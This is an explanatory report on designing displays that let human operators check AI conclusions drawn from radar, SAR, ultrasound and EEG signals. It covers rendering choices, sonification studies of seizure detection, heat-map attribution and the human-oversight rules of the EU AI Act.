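# Showing human operators the evidence behind AI conclusions drawn from radar, ultrasound and other signals people cannot sense

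## What the sensor measures and what the operator has to decide

Many AI systems draw conclusions from signals that people cannot see or hear. A program may report a ship based on radar echoes, a leaking gas pipe based on ultrasonic recordings, or a seizure based on faint voltages on the scalp. The operator is the person who must decide whether to act on the report. Because the operator cannot sense the signal, they can check the report only through something people can perceive, such as a picture, a sound, a highlighted region, a sentence or a number.

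The design of these displays draws on two fields: signal processing, which puts raw measurements into usable form, and explainable AI, which looks for human-readable reasons behind a model's output. In this report, evidence means whatever in a sensor's measurement makes the system's conclusion more or less probable. This is narrower than the everyday sense, since a confident sentence on a console does not count as evidence unless something in the measurement supports it.

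### What the sensors record

A radar sends out a pulse of radio waves and records the echoes that come back. The pulse travels at the speed of light, c, which is about 300,000 km per second, and has to go out and return, so an object whose echo arrives after a delay t is at a range of R = ct/2. An echo that arrives after 10 microseconds comes from an object 1.5 km away.

Motion towards or away from the antenna shifts the frequency of the echo by 2v/λ, where v is the speed along the line of sight and λ is the wavelength. Harbour radars commonly work near 9.4 gigahertz, a wavelength of 3.2 cm. A ferry heading straight for the antenna at 10.3 metres per second raises the frequency of its echo by about 640 hertz, less than one part in ten million. A radar built to measure this shift can calculate the ferry's speed from it. A stationary boat produces no shift, and neither does a quay or a lamp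 post.

The returning wave also has a phase, which is the point in its cycle at which it arrives. At a wavelength of 3.2 cm, moving an object one millimetre further away changes the phase of its echo by about 22 degrees, so phase can reveal much smaller differences in distance than delay can. However, the phase repeats with every 1.6 cm of distance, and a single reading does not show which cycle it belongs to.

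Ordinary radar uses the antenna's beam to measure direction, and the measurement is coarse. At this wavelength, a 3 m antenna has a beam about 16 m wide at a distance of 1.5 km. A 5 m boat is much narrower than that, so its echo appears as a smear whose width comes mostly from the beam. An operator therefore can't recognise the boat by the shape of its echo.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) uses a moving antenna to achieve the resolution of a much larger one. An aircraft or satellite records echoes from many positions along its path, and a computer uses their phases to combine them as if one enormous antenna had received them all. A satellite 700 km from its target, with a 10 m antenna and a wavelength of 5.6 cm, has a beam about 4 km wide on the ground, yet SAR processing can resolve detail along the flight path down to about 5 m, half the antenna's length. Satellites have carried SAR since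 Seasat-A in 1978. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recounts its use in watching shipping and fisheries and in recognising vehicles and aircraft. People use it for these tasks largely because it works at night and in nearly all weather.

The resulting image looks like a photograph, so people read it like one and can misinterpret it. Zhou and colleagues list what makes SAR images hard to interpret by eye, including speckle, geometric distortion and complicated scattering. Speckle is a grain that covers even a uniform field, because each point in the image sums the echoes of many small reflectors, which add up or cancel out depending on their phases. Geometric distortion occurs because the radar sorts everything by distance. The top of a tower can be nearer to a satellite than the base is, so the tower appears to lean towards the sensor and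 overlaps the ground in front of it. Brightness can also mislead people. Smooth water looks black because it reflects the pulse away, while a small metal corner can look brighter than a building because it sends the pulse straight back.

An ultrasonic microphone is simpler. It records air pressure over time like any microphone, but fast enough to capture frequencies above about 20 kilohertz, the upper limit of human hearing. A recorder must take more than two samples per cycle, so one that takes 250,000 samples a second can capture sound up to nearly 125 kilohertz. The calls of many bats and the hiss of gas escaping through a small hole fall in this range. High frequencies fade quickly in air, losing roughly a decibel per metre at 40 kilohertz, so a silent recording from across a factory hall is weak evidence that nothing is leaking. Medical ultrasound works more like radar, with a probe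 that sends pulses of several megahertz into the body and times their echoes.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp a few hundred times a second. These differences are typically tens of microvolts. Each reading combines the activity of many neurons, blurred by the skull. Blinks and clenched jaws often produce larger voltages than the brain does. A half-hour recording from 20 electrodes at 250 samples a second contains nine million readings.

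### Patterns that a model can use and a person cannot

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal weights until its outputs match the labels on example recordings. The model receives these recordings as numbers, and training does not favour numbers that correspond to something a person could see or hear. The model can use a four-degree phase change between successive echoes, or an eight-millisecond lag between two electrodes, as readily as a bright spot, if it accompanies the label often enough. A model can also add up very small deviations across all nine million numbers of an EEG, which no one can do by looking at its twenty traces.

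Suppose most of the boats in the training recordings came from one radar station with a faint, regular interference. A model can learn to depend on that interference and still score well on every test recording from the same station. The operator would want to know this, but could not learn it from an accuracy figure measured at that station.

The engineers' choice of input also limits what the model can use. Zhou and colleagues confine their survey to single-channel amplitude images, which they describe as the most widely deployed format in the field. An amplitude image keeps the strength of the echo at each point and discards the phase, so a classifier that receives only such images cannot have used phase, even if the radar recorded it. The model may therefore receive much less than the sensor recorded, and only some of what it receives may affect its answer.

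### What a display can be faithful to

A display might show the operator the measurement itself, converted into a picture or a sound by a fixed rule. It might mark an attribution, which is an estimate of which part of the measurement the model used. Or it might state the strength of the conclusion, as a probability or an alarm level. People easily confuse these. An operator who sees only "boat, 94%" can't tell which echo produced that conclusion, and a bright box around the echo doesn't show how often such echoes turn out to be boats.

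The operator's display needs two kinds of fidelity, and it can have one without the other. Fidelity to the measurement is how much of what the sensor recorded appears on the screen, without additions. Fidelity to the model is how closely the reasons on the screen match what determined the model's output.

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a harbour radar's antenna turns once every three seconds, and a classifier sorts the echoes into boats, buoys and rough water. The classifier's output depends almost wholly on persistence, since a hull returns an echo on nearly every turn while a wave crest appears only briefly. One possible display draws the latest turn exactly as the antenna received it, with a box around the suspicious echo. This display is faithful to the measurement but shows almost nothing of what the model based its output on. The controller sees a ragged smudge, judges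 it by its shape, and may dismiss an echo that has come back on 19 of the last 20 turns.

If a clean chart replaces the radar picture, with a boat symbol and the line "echo present on 19 of 20 turns", the controller sees the classifier's true reason but not what surrounds the echo. There could be a large moored ship at exactly the same distance, a few degrees to one side. Such a strong reflector can produce a false echo through the beam's weak side lobes, and the false echo persists if the ship does not move. The controller would then see an accurate reason for reporting a boat that does not exist, without the one view that might have revealed the mistake.

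In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) sort explanations of a model's decisions by where they come from. An introspective explanation comes from the same process that produced the decision. In the clearest case, a post-hoc rationalisation comes from a separate module that watches the decisions and has no more information than any other outside observer. Sheh and Monteath argue that infinitely many explanations can fit a given set of decisions, but only one matches the process that produced them. A rationalisation that has fitted every case so far may fail on the next one, and in general the only way to find out where it fails is by probing. A reader may also be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have been given.

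An explanation can also be perfectly faithful to the model and still be useless. A printout of every weight and activation in a neural network would be exact, but Sheh and Monteath point out that for all but the most trivial problems nobody could understand it.

They are more relaxed about rationalisation where the aim is a good user experience. If a service robot does something surprising, its user, who wants to be comfortable with the machine, may be better off with a plausible account than with the true one. But the harbour controller needs to find out whether this particular report is wrong, and a plausible reason that the classifier never used makes a wrong report harder to catch.

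### Writing the decision down first

The operator's task determines how much of this belongs on the screen. In *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024) begin interface design by analyzing what different users need, before any work on generating explanations, and they hold that no single design fits every application. The specification for a sensor display can fit on one page. It names the decision, the possible actions, the consequences of each error, the deadline and the people who will check the conclusion.

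In the harbour, the classifier reports a small stationary boat 1.5 km ahead of a ferry that is moving at 20 knots, or 10.3 metres per second. Contact is 1,500 / 10.3 = 146 seconds away. The ferry needs 90 seconds to avoid the boat, and the radio call takes 15. What remains for the controller is

146 − 90 − 15 = 41 seconds.

That has to cover noticing the alert, understanding it and choosing, and a richer display takes longer to read.

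| Item | Harbour example (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to call the ferry about the reported boat |
| Possible actions | Tell the ferry to slow down or turn; pass on a warning and leave the manoeuvre to the captain; wait for another turn of the antenna; do nothing |
| Cost of a needless call | Delay, a few passengers off their feet, a crew that takes the next call less seriously |
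| Cost of a missed boat | A collision, probably with deaths aboard the small boat |
| Deadline | 41 seconds from the alert |
| Who checks | The controller in seconds, an analyst in minutes, an investigator over months |

Each 100 m of distance gives the controller about 10 seconds to decide. If the classifier needs longer to collect enough echoes and reports the boat at 1.2 km, the controller has 12 seconds. At about 1,080 m, any call would come too late. Slowing the ferry to 15 knots would give the controller 89 seconds, if the avoiding manoeuvre still took 90. Slowing the ferries might therefore do more than redesigning the screen to help controllers weigh the evidence properly.

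The antenna turns once every three seconds, so it makes about 13 more turns within the 41 seconds. The controller can let a few go by to see whether the echo persists, but the ferry gets 31 m closer with each turn.

The costs of the two errors determine how sure the controller needs to be. Let p be the probability that the boat is really there, and assume that a call in time always prevents the collision. Calling is then the better choice when the expected loss from staying silent exceeds the expected loss from a needless call:

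p × (cost of a missed boat) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless call).

If a missed boat is 200 times as bad as a needless call, the controller should call whenever p, the probability of a boat, is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. Nobody would describe so small a chance as a finding that there is a boat. A display that reports "boat" only when the classifier puts the probability above 50% uses a threshold that would be right if the two errors were equally bad. But the low threshold would send the ferry a great many needless calls, and if the crew stops responding promptly, each needless call will do more harm than the table accounts for.

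Writing down the decision also shows which evidence matters. Zhou and colleagues separate detection, which finds where a possible target is, from classification, which assigns it to a category. The label "small boat" involves both. The ferry must avoid a drifting container just as much as a boat, so the controller's decision depends almost entirely on whether something solid is there, rather than a wave or a false echo. Evidence that distinguishes boats from containers would take up seconds the controller does not have. A fisheries officer who wants to know what kind of vessel is in a closed area would need the evidence for classification more than the evidence for detection.

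Kong and colleagues divide the audience for explanations by role and expertise. In their scheme, ordinary users need simple accounts, and technically skilled users such as pilots need detail specific to their field. Developers want the inner workings of the model, while regulators and insurers look for compliance and dependability. The scheme is useful, but an operator's skill does not determine how much time they have. A harbour controller may be able to follow a detailed technical account of an echo but have no chance to read it in 41 seconds.

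Someone with ten minutes can do much more with the same report. A supervisor might replay the last few minutes of radar returns, compare them with camera footage, and decide whether the alarm should stay active for the next ferry. An analyst of satellite SAR images can check an earlier pass over the same water.

The investigator starts work after something has gone wrong and has months to find the cause. Sheh and Monteath place forensic and compliance work at the demanding end of their scheme. These users need the true reason for a decision, so they have to know whether an explanation is introspective or a rationalisation, and they will put up with considerable difficulty to find out. The designer has to provide for them well before any accident by making the system store the raw measurement, the exact version of the model and the picture that was on the controller's screen. Without these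 records, nobody can later establish whether the sensor, the classifier or the display was at fault.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers to supply a high-risk AI system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate, "correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", taking account of the interpretation tools and methods available (consolidated text, European Commission's *Article 14* page). The same paragraph requires that these people can stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on the system and can disregard or override its output. It does not prescribe a picture, a highlighted region or a probability, or distinguish fidelity to the measurement from fidelity to the model, so a provider could presumably argue that any of the displays above complies.

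Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can qualify. The first is that the system is a product covered by the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Many medical devices meet both conditions, so an EEG seizure detector could well qualify this way. The second is that the system is used for a listed purpose in one of the eight sensitive areas of Annex III, which include biometrics and critical infrastructure.

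The harbour classifier does not clearly fit either category. According to RTR, the Austrian communications regulator, the infrastructure heading covers safety components for critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but not shipping. The copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu lists marine equipment in Section B of Annex I. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly to Section B products, and Article 14 is not one of them. A radar on shore may not count as marine equipment, but the Act could still cover it through another product law, such as the one on radio equipment, so a lawyer would need to determine the classifier's status.

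*Article 2*, in the amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes AI systems from the Act where and in so far as they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Much radar serves both military and civilian purposes. A ship classifier used by both a navy and a civilian coastguard is still subject to the Act in its civilian role.

The Article 14 duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market or in service by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. If such a system is intended for public authorities, which would include many harbour authorities, its providers and deployers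 must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

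## Turning measurements into pictures and sounds

The most direct way to show an operator a measurement is to convert it into a picture or sound, called a rendering, by a fixed, known rule. The rule doesn't depend on the AI system's conclusion, so the operator can use the rendering to check that conclusion. But nearly every rule discards some information, and an operator who doesn't know what is missing can easily assume that something the rendering doesn't show isn't there.

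### From echoes to a range-Doppler map

A car's radar typically works near 77 gigahertz and sends out chirps, short bursts whose frequency rises steadily. The radar mixes each returning echo with the chirp it is still sending. Because the echo left earlier, its frequency is lower, and the difference grows with distance. A Fourier transform, the standard calculation for splitting a signal into its frequencies, can therefore turn the samples from one chirp into a list of echo strengths by distance.

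The radar measures speed by comparing echoes from many chirps. The wavelength is 3.9 mm, so a person walking towards the radar at 1.5 metres per second shifts the echo by about 770 hertz. If the chirps are 50 microseconds apart, the phase of the walker's echo changes by about 14 degrees from each chirp to the next. Another Fourier transform, run across 256 chirps at each distance, converts this phase change into a speed. The output is a range-Doppler map, a grid with distance along one side, speed along the other, and the strength of the echo in each cell.

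The transforms lose no information. Each cell contains a complex number that records both the strength and the phase of the echo, so a computer could reverse the calculation and recover the samples. The transforms also set how finely the map separates speeds. The 256 chirps last 12.8 milliseconds, and the resolution is the wavelength divided by twice that time, or 0.15 metres per second. Doubling the number of chirps would halve this figure, but the map would then combine 25.6 milliseconds of events into one picture.

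The losses begin when software prepares the map for detection or display. *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026) describes a processing chain for small aircraft in which software averages the maps from all the antennas and squares the magnitude of each cell. Squaring the magnitude removes the phase, and averaging removes direction, because a radar works out direction from small phase differences between its antennas. Someone looking at the averaged map can see that an object is 20 m away and approaching, but not whether it is to the left or right.

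Many radars then reduce the map to a scatter of points. The usual method, constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, estimates the background level around each cell from its neighbours and keeps the cell only if its signal exceeds that level by a set margin. As *3D Object Reconstruction with mmWave Radars* (2025) explains, a threshold set too high misses real objects, while one set too low fills the picture with noise and clutter. In the harbour, a small boat close to a large ship could vanish because the ship's echo raises the background estimate that the boat's echo must exceed.

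*4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranks the forms of radar data by what they preserve. Raw samples keep the most phase information and the most weak echoes, whereas a point cloud leaves out every echo below the threshold. According to *CaRLi-V* (2025), a point cloud also loses information about the shape, size and continuity of objects. That paper proposes storing a speed for every cell of space instead. This format keeps only the speed of the strongest echo in each cell, so if a cyclist shares a cell with a parked van that returns a stronger echo, the cyclist's speed is lost.

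An empty patch between the dots therefore means only that no echo passed the threshold. A display can show any weaker echoes by drawing the full map underneath the dots or by letting the operator lower the threshold.

### SAR images and spectrograms

A SAR image also starts with chirps. *SARLink* (2024) describes two stages of processing. Range compression uses the known shape of the chirp to sort the echoes by distance. Azimuth compression then sorts them by position along the flight path, using the change in their phase as the satellite passes. The image is still complex-valued at this point, so it retains the phase information.

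Radar images preserve information about time less well. A satellite with a beam 4 km wide, travelling at about 7.5 km per second, receives echoes from each spot for roughly half a second. The processing merges these echoes into one still image on the assumption that nothing moved. If a ship is moving towards the satellite, the phase of its echo changes much as it would for a stationary ship further along the flight path. A ship 700 km away, moving towards the satellite at 5 metres per second, therefore appears about 470 m from its true position, often well away from its wake.

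The size of the pixels can also mislead people. *SARLO-80* (2026), a dataset of SAR scenes from around the world, resamples every scene to a spacing of 80 cm, although the original data range from 0.2 to 2 m. For the coarser scenes, the software fills in the missing high frequencies with zeros, which adds pixels but no detail. For the finer scenes, it cuts off high frequencies, which removes real detail. A viewer cannot tell from the finished image which of these happened.

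The usual picture of a waveform, such as an ultrasonic recording or an EEG, is a spectrogram. A computer cuts the recording into short windows, runs a Fourier transform on each, and draws the strength of each frequency as a shade in a column. Side by side, the columns show how the energy at each frequency changes over time. Radar engineers use the same method to follow Doppler shifts. *Micro-Doppler-Coded Drone Identification* (2024) mentions swinging arms and legs, helicopter blades and birds' wings among the movements this method has revealed.

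A spectrogram window of T seconds can separate frequencies about 1/T hertz apart but can't place an event much more precisely than T. With 1 ms windows, a 5 ms bat call fills five columns, in frequency steps of 1 kHz. With 10 ms windows, the steps shrink to 100 Hz, but the whole call fits inside one column and any sweep in pitch appears as a smear. No single window length gives both fine timing and fine frequency detail, so an analyst may want two spectrograms of the same recording.

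An ordinary spectrogram also discards phase. Suppose an EEG model relies on a rhythm reaching one electrode eight milliseconds before another. If the rhythm is steady, the two electrodes' spectrograms would look the same with or without the lag.

### Fitting a radar image into 256 greys

Radar echoes vary in strength far more than a screen can vary in brightness. Engineers measure echo strength in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which every 10 dB means a factor of ten in power. *Synthesizing Optical and SAR Imagery From Land Cover Maps* (2020) notes that echo strength can swing between −30 and 10 dB over a few metres, from buildings to roads. That 40 dB difference is a factor of 10,000. A common picture file stores 8 bits per pixel, enough for 256 shades of grey. If software assigned those shades in proportion to power, any echo 30 dB weaker than the brightest would appear black.

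Logarithmic compression instead assigns equal steps in brightness to equal ratios of power. Values from the Sentinel-1 radar satellites typically lie between −25 and 0 dB, according to *CloudBreaker* (2025). If the software shows only that range, dividing it into 255 steps gives 0.098 dB per step, a change in power of about 2%. The natural grain of a radar image involves much larger variations in power, so storing the picture in 8 bits loses almost nothing a person could use.

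Clipping values to a display range removes detail from the picture. *U-NetMN and SegNetMN* (2025) used Sentinel-1 scenes of the Santarém region of Brazil, with values from −48.85 to 11.79 dB. The low values come from smooth surfaces, particularly water. If the display has a floor of −25 dB, everything below it turns the same black, although the strongest of those echoes is over 200 times as powerful as the weakest. An operator would then be unable to see a faint trace on calm water that a model given the unclipped values might find easily.

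Showing the full range would reduce precision only slightly, since the steps between greys would grow only to 0.24 dB. But it would also reduce contrast, because the typical 25 dB would span only about 105 of the 256 greys. A slider that moves the floor and ceiling would let the operator restore contrast, but adjusting it would take some time.

Software often chooses the limits automatically. *OmniEarth* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that interpret satellite images, converts SAR data to decibels, clips each scene at its 2nd and 98th percentiles and maps the rest to 256 greys. In a scene of open sea with a million pixels, the brightest 20,000 would all become the same white. If ships cover 500 of them, the other 19,500 are ordinary sea that happened to look bright. The operator can still spot a ship as a cluster of white pixels, but can no longer tell that its echo was a hundred times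 stronger than its surroundings.

Percentile limits also change from image to image, so the same grey may represent different signal strengths in two images of the same harbour. Comparing today's image with last week's requires fixed limits.

*Temporal Sensitivity Analysis of Tessera Embeddings* (2026) stores Sentinel-1 values in 16 bits, in steps of 0.005 dB with a floor at −50 dB. This format holds far more detail than a picture file, but it uses zero both for the floor and for places with no data. A display built on it could therefore use the same black for places where the radar detected nothing and places it never scanned. Giving missing data a colour that appears nowhere else in the picture would be safer.

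### False colour and misleading shapes

False colour assigns visible colours to quantities that have none. A radar can send waves that vibrate vertically and record the part of the echo that still vibrates vertically (VV) or the part that has turned horizontal (VH). *Sentinel2Cap* (2026) draws VV as red, VH as green, and the difference between them as blue. Because the values are in decibels, their difference represents the ratio of the two channels' powers, so the blue adds no third measurement.

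*Sentinel2Cap* uses a third channel partly because its vision-language model takes three-channel input. In the resulting image, green means a strong VH echo, whatever caused it, but human viewers will tend to take green for plants and blue for water. A colour scale for a single quantity can also mislead. On a rainbow scale, a smooth rise in echo strength seems to have a sharp edge where yellow turns to red.

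Shapes cause more trouble than colours. When a radar satellite looks down at 35 degrees from the vertical, a 50 m tower appears to lean towards it, an effect called layover. In the image, the roof appears about 71 m from the base, on top of whatever stands there. In a photograph taken from the same position, the roof would lean the opposite way, so someone used to aerial photographs could easily attribute the tower's bright streak to a building on the wrong side of the street.

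The tower casts a radar shadow, a strip of ground about 35 m long that the beam can't reach and that looks as black as smooth water. Radar images also foreshorten slopes that face the satellite. A 20-degree hillside that covers 100 m on a map shrinks to about 48 m in the image, and it looks brighter because the same echoes fall in a smaller area.

*Reciprocal Translation between SAR and Optical Remote Sensing Images* (Fu, Xu and Jin, 2019) compares SAR images with optical images of the same places. In the radar versions, the gaps between low houses disappeared, layover and shadow hid small roads, and ripples on water did not always show up. Fu and colleagues report that experts often learn to read SAR by studying such pairs side by side, which suggests that an operator would benefit from seeing a recent photograph next to the radar image. They instead trained a network to generate camera-like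 images from radar, which can introduce detail the radar never recorded.

Speckle, the grain in these images, can mislead people on a smaller scale. Under standard speckle statistics, about one pixel in ten in an unaveraged image of a perfectly uniform field is below a tenth of the average strength, and one in twenty is above three times the average. Viewers can mistake these dots for objects, as they would be in a photograph. Speckle is also multiplicative, so stronger areas look grainier. For this reason, *A Two-Stage Cascade for Near-Real-Time Forest Anomaly Detection* (2026) converts its radar data to decibels, a scale on which the grain is about equally large everywhere, before calculating any statistics. Averaging blocks of four by four pixels would reduce the grain to a quarter if the pixels varied independently, but a boat that covered one or two of the sixteen pixels might no longer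 be visible.

### Making silent signals audible

Sound suits an operator whose eyes are busy, and people are good at noticing rhythm. But a 5-millisecond bat call at 45 kilohertz is far above the range of human hearing. Three common methods make it audible.

Heterodyning multiplies the signal by a steady tone. If a call is at 45 kilohertz and the tone is at 43, the product contains their difference, 2 kilohertz, and their sum, 88 kilohertz. A filter removes the sum, and the listener immediately hears the 2 kilohertz sound as a brief tick. However, the method covers only a narrow band around the chosen tone. With a filter that passes sounds up to 5 kilohertz, a call at 55 kilohertz would produce no sound. A call at 41 kilohertz would also come out at 2 kilohertz, so the pitch alone doesn't identify the original frequency. Heterodyning is better suited to finding a gas leak, because the hiss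 covers a wide range of frequencies and the listener can move the microphone and immediately hear it grow louder.

Frequency division produces one cycle of output for every ten cycles of input, for example. The 225 cycles of the bat call become about 22, at 4.5 kilohertz, and still last 5 milliseconds. This works in real time and across the whole band, but a simple divider follows only the strongest sound at each moment, so it misses a faint call underneath a loud one. It also loses the loudness unless the device restores it separately.

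Time expansion plays the recording slowly. At a tenth of the speed, the call lasts 50 milliseconds at 4.5 kilohertz, long enough for a listener to hear its pitch sweep, and the recording keeps all its detail. But one second of recording takes ten seconds to hear. An operator with the harbour controller's 41 seconds could hear only about four seconds of the recording, and a person or a program would have to select them.

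Some radar signals need no conversion to be heard. An amplifier and a loudspeaker are enough to play the walker's 770 hertz shift, a comfortable pitch close to the second G above middle C on a piano. A car at 50 km/h would produce about 7.1 kilohertz. But a person walking across the beam is nearly inaudible, because sideways motion produces almost no shift. A single audio channel also doesn't distinguish approaching from receding. The method would fail in the harbour, because the stationary boat that the ferry might hit would produce no tone.

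### Hearing a seizure

Brain activity, unlike bat calls, is too slow to hear. Most of a newborn's EEG lies between about 0.5 and 13 hertz, according to *A method for AI assisted human interpretation of neonatal EEG* (Gomez-Quintana, O'Shea and colleagues, 2022), while human hearing begins at about 20 hertz. Playing the EEG 60 times faster would raise a 3-hertz rhythm to 180 hertz and compress an hour into a minute, but a ten-second seizure would last only a sixth of a second. Other methods avoid the speed-up by using the EEG to control an artificial sound, or by raising the EEG's pitch with a phase vocoder, which changes frequency without changing duration.

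In an early test, *Rapidly Learned Identification of Epileptic Seizures from Sonified EEG*, Loui, Koplin-Green and colleagues (2014) turned ten-second recordings from one pair of electrodes into notes on a pentatonic scale. Psychology students listened to 26 clips, half of them seizures, and sorted them into seizures and non-seizures. They then heard six labelled examples, which took about a minute, and sorted 26 new clips. Among the 43 students with usable data, average accuracy rose from 53.1%, which is indistinguishable from guessing, to 63.4%. The researchers considered this too low for practical use.

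Their conversion may be partly to blame. It kept only every 20th sample, leaving 12.8 per second, too few to represent any rhythm faster than 6.4 hertz. Unless the signal was filtered first, a 13-hertz rhythm would appear as a slow drift of 0.2 hertz. The software also varied the loudness of the notes at random, even though signal strength can help identify a seizure. One of the three seizure examples used in training may not have contained a full seizure. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

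In *Detecting silent seizures by their sound*, Parvizi, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) got much better results by using the EEG to control the pitch, loudness and tone of an artificial voice in real time. Normal activity sounds quiet and smooth, while a seizure sounds loud and strongly rhythmic. After a four-minute training video, 34 medical students and 30 nurses listened to 84 fifteen-second samples and judged whether each was a seizure. For comparison, 12 neurologists and 29 medical students (27 in the paper's methods section) read ordinary EEG traces of the same samples.

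Seven samples were seizures, 25 showed seizure-like patterns, and 52 were normal or slow. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that people detect, and specificity is the share of the remaining samples that they correctly rule out. Both depend heavily on whether the seizure-like patterns count as true cases.

| Group | Seizures only: sensitivity | Seizures only: specificity | Including seizure-like: sensitivity | Including seizure-like: specificity |
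|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, by sound | 98% | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| Nurses, by sound | 95% | 65% | 77% | 82% |
| Neurologists, by traces | 86% | 87% | 88% | 90% |
| Students, by traces | 76% | 65% | 62% | 65% |

The paper's abstract combines the listeners' best figures, which are their sensitivity for seizures alone and their specificity for the wider category. No single definition of a true case gives both. When only seizures count as true cases, the listeners caught nearly all of them, but each raised about 26 false alarms on the other 77 samples. About 18 of those were on seizure-like patterns, which even specialists often find hard to classify. That many false alarms could be reasonable for a first check at the bedside when no specialist is available, and Parvizi and colleagues recommend the method for this kind of triage.

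Seven seizures is a small sample, even with many listeners. A method that caught only 65% of seizures would still catch all seven about one time in twenty. The researchers also picked each 15-second sample to represent the activity described in the original specialist's report, which probably made the task easier than listening to an unedited recording. The sound covered one pair of electrodes on each side of the head, so listeners could miss a seizure confined to another area. Two of the four authors invented the method and co-founded Ceribell, the company that licensed it.

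Some results from hospital wards look stronger than the evidence behind them. *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care*, a 2025 review, describes a study of 34 intensive-care patients in which listening to the EEG as sound raised doctors' sensitivity for seizures from 0 to 100% and their specificity from 76% to 85%. Only one patient had a seizure while the doctors were listening, so the increase in sensitivity is based on one person. The increase in specificity is based on many more patients and deserves more attention.

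Adding sound to traces that people can already see may help less. Chin, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *EEG Sonification improves sleep staging performance in novice stagers*, asked 40 people to classify stages of sleep with and without the EEG playing as audio. Contrary to their hypothesis, the sound did not improve accuracy, speed or workload overall. The benefit for novices appeared when they split the participants by experience, and a subgroup finding is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

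Gomez-Quintana and colleagues used an AI detector to control how an EEG is played as sound. The detector estimates the probability of a seizure every second, and the software uses the estimate to set the playback speed. In the version they tested, likely seizures play at 60 times normal speed and the rest plays much faster, so an hour of EEG takes about five seconds on average. The software also lowers the volume where the estimated probability is low.

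They played the results to 23 clinicians, who judged one- to two-hour recordings from 79 newborns. By majority vote, the clinicians identified 42 of the 47 babies with seizures and 25 of the 32 without, a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.78. This beat the detector alone at every threshold. But a vote among 23 people is likely to be more reliable than one clinician on a night shift. The clinicians also heard only the AI-guided version, so the test didn't measure how much the guidance contributed.

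The detector's average score was 0.79 in the recordings where clinicians found the seizures and 0.23 in the five where they missed them, and the score separated the two groups almost perfectly. The missed seizures had weaker signals, but the design also made them harder to hear, because the software plays a seizure faster and more quietly when the detector gives it a low score. At the average speed of about 720 times normal, a five-minute seizure lasts 0.4 seconds, compared with 5 seconds if the detector recognises it. Listeners therefore have little chance of catching seizures the detector misses, although they can reject its false alarms.

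Newer results with the same kind of AI-guided sound are less encouraging. *M2EEG-VR* (Creed, Pampana and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 people, 16 of them with no EEG experience, on ten recordings in a virtual-reality headset. They averaged 6.1 out of 10 by reading traces, 5.5 by sound and 7.6 with both, where guessing would give 5. Everyone used traces first, then sound, then both, on the same ten recordings, so they had already worked through each recording twice before the last round. The combination may well help, but this experiment can't separate its effect from familiarity with the recordings.

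The AI-guided sound is not a pure rendering as defined here, because its rule depends on the model's output. It directs attention well but is a poor independent check. A button that plays the same recording at constant speed would let the operator hear what the detector did not flag.

### The model may have used something else

Even a rendering made without AI shows only what the sensor recorded, not what the model used. *SARLO-80* stores complex radar data with an amplitude preview for each patch. The preview omits phase, but a model trained on the complex data could base its whole conclusion on phase. In *OmniEarth*, the models receive the same clipped 8-bit pictures that a person would see, so an operator with access to the original data could instead find a detail that the model never received.

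A picture of a signal can contain evidence that people can't see. In *Micro-Doppler-Coded Drone Identification*, the frequency lines that identify a drone are clear when the signal is strong but disappear into the background as noise increases. A neural network still outperformed a simpler matching method in those noisy conditions. An operator who saw only noise in the same spectrogram would have no good reason to trust or overrule the network.

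Wu and colleagues add that the processing inside a particular radar can mislead a model in the same way as one station's interference. Even a flawless picture of the scene would not show the operator that this had happened. Heat maps, which mark the parts of the input that influenced the model's output, are an attempt to supply that information.

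## Showing which part of the signal the model used

A heat map shows an attribution by laying colours over a picture of the signal, usually with the brightest colour on the parts that mattered most. Radar researchers mostly borrow their attribution methods from computer vision. Different methods can produce different attributions for the same model and echo.

### Three methods on one radar map

Suppose a car's radar picks up a person walking 20 m ahead. On the range-Doppler map, the body is a compact bright spot at 20 m and 1.5 m/s. The swinging arms and legs add a fainter streak at the same distance, spread over neighbouring speeds. The rest of the map is background. A classifier gives the whole map a score of 10 for "pedestrian". The scores in this example are invented.

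Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works on convolutional networks, which pass a picture through layers of small pattern detectors. In the last of these layers, each detector k produces a feature map Aₖ, a coarse grid that records where its pattern appeared. *Opening the Black-Box* (2024), a review of explainable AI in remote sensing, gives the formula as

heat = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ),

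where αₖ is the average gradient, meaning how much the pedestrian score would rise if the values in grid k rose slightly. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one detector responds to compact echoes and has α = 0.5, while another responds to long smears and has α = −0.3. If their values at the walker's position are 4 and 1, the heat there is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. At a guard rail, where the values are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.9 and the map stays blank. The operator therefore never sees the evidence against the conclusion.

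The coarse grid also limits what Grad-CAM can separate. If the network reduces 256 speeds to 8 columns, each column covers nearly 5 metres per second, so the walker's body and limbs will probably appear as one patch of colour.

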